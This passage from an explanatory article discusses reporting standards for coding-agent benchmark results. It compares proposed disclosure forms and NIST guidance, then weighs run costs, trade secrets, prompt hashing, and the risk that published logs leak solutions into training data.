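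The proposal in *Coding Agents Have Converged* is the easiest to adopt, since it adds only a few machine-readable labels to each leaderboard entry. Those labels would have let its researchers sort the submissions without correcting model names by hand, but wouldn't reveal differences in effort or network access. The package in *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) is better for finding out why an agent failed, but it isn't enough to compare two models because it has no field for the model's settings.

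Moghadasi and Ghaderi's form is the most complete of the three, and it comes as a file that software can check. The check catches a missing field or a word where a number should be, but it would accept a temperature of 999. Moghadasi and Ghaderi leave out training-data overlap because they consider it a separate problem. That makes sense for a form about how a test was run, but readers who compare models need both kinds of information.

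The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, is instead for people who build benchmarks. It mainly helps them check that their tasks and tests measure what they should, so a benchmark could satisfy the checklist and still have a leaderboard full of unlabelled entries.

Official guidance is more general. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to voluntary practices for benchmarking language models and agents, with comments open until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several practices in the draft that match the form, including documenting settings, reporting results for individual tasks as well as totals, and qualifying claims. The draft treats releasing full logs as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers also want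 NIST to make it a basic requirement to repeat runs and report the variation on each task.

A separate NIST report on uncertainty, described in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common analyses can rely on unstated assumptions or confuse different meanings of performance. A team that reports an uncertainty interval should therefore state whether it covers only random variation between attempts or also variation from the choice of tasks.

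The International Network, whose members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, published its guidance in July 2026. The guidance excludes agent evaluations from its scope and refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft and Zhu and colleagues' paper. Evaluators of coding agents therefore have plenty of official advice, but there is no official form for them to complete.

Leaderboards could fix much of this without waiting for a standard. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that a leaderboard accept a form with each score, show which fields the submitter filled in, and group entries that use the same benchmark version and scaffold. Harbor's automatic records would make the form more reliable because nobody would have to remember or copy the settings. Fields that Harbor doesn't record, such as overlap checks, would still depend on the developer.

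### Cost, secrets and published answers

The minimum report requires only one run because repeated runs are expensive. At roughly $3 per task, the rate in one of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiments, a single run of 731 tasks costs about $2,200 and five runs cost about $11,000. A single run with per-task verdicts is often more useful than the average of five runs without them, because readers can compare the verdicts with another system's task by task.

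A team that can't afford to run the whole benchmark can run a subset, as long as it publishes the list of tasks so that others can test rival systems on them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi object to subsets only when researchers don't disclose them. Filling in the form should take almost no effort once the scaffold does it automatically, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi added this feature to two open scaffolds with about 30 lines of code each.

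Outside funding can also help with the cost. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI have given grants for the experiments on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. These grants let the maintainers test more systems, but companies are then paying for tests of their own models. That is a good reason to name the funders in a report.

A more serious objection is that disclosure could expose trade secrets. Companies submitted 74 of the 133 Verified entries that Martinez and Franch studied, and some might stay away if a leaderboard required more detail. The researchers think the light requirements may have encouraged companies to take part, though their data can't prove it. They recommend a short list of informative fields as a compromise.

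A rival learns almost nothing about how a scaffold works from most of the minimum report, such as the number of attempts, the time limit or the tasks that were left out. The prompts are more sensitive, but a developer can publish a hash of them, a short code calculated from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the prompts but changes if anyone edits them, so the developer can later prove to an evaluator that two scores came from the same prompts. A developer that won't name its model can still enter a leaderboard as a product, but readers shouldn't use that entry to compare models.

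Publishing logs also creates a training-data risk, because the log of a successful attempt contains a working solution that a developer may later train on, deliberately or not. Terminal-Bench publishes the whole record of each submission, and it has already had to remove two tasks because their solutions were public. The added harm is much larger for new or private tasks, where a log may be the only public copy of an answer. It is probably smaller for SWE-bench, since the human-written fixes have been on GitHub for years.

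Keeping every log private isn't a good solution either, because outsiders need logs to find copied fixes and broken tool calls. On a customer service benchmark, the Princeton researchers could tell only from the logs that wrong charges and refunds were the agents' most common violation. For private tasks, a reasonable compromise is to publish the verdicts and failure counts immediately, give the logs to a few outside reviewers, and release the logs publicly when the tasks are retired. For old public tasks, the benefit of open logs seems to outweigh the harm.

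An evaluator can also keep the tasks private and run the models itself. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme begins with models that process images and text, so it doesn't yet help with coding agents.

The last objection is that any fixed form will go out of date. This has partly happened with temperature, which several recent models don't let users set. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's form, published in May 2026, has fields for temperature and random seed but none for reasoning effort, which often matters more. The form therefore needs its own version number. Its maintainers should add a field when a new setting starts to affect scores, and keep each old field while people still cite scores that depended on it.

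Scores also go out of date, which is why Badertdinov and colleagues keep collecting new tasks. A complete form can't prevent this, but it can keep an old score useful for longer. If the recorded versions of the tasks, grader and scaffold are still available, an evaluator can run a new model under the old conditions.
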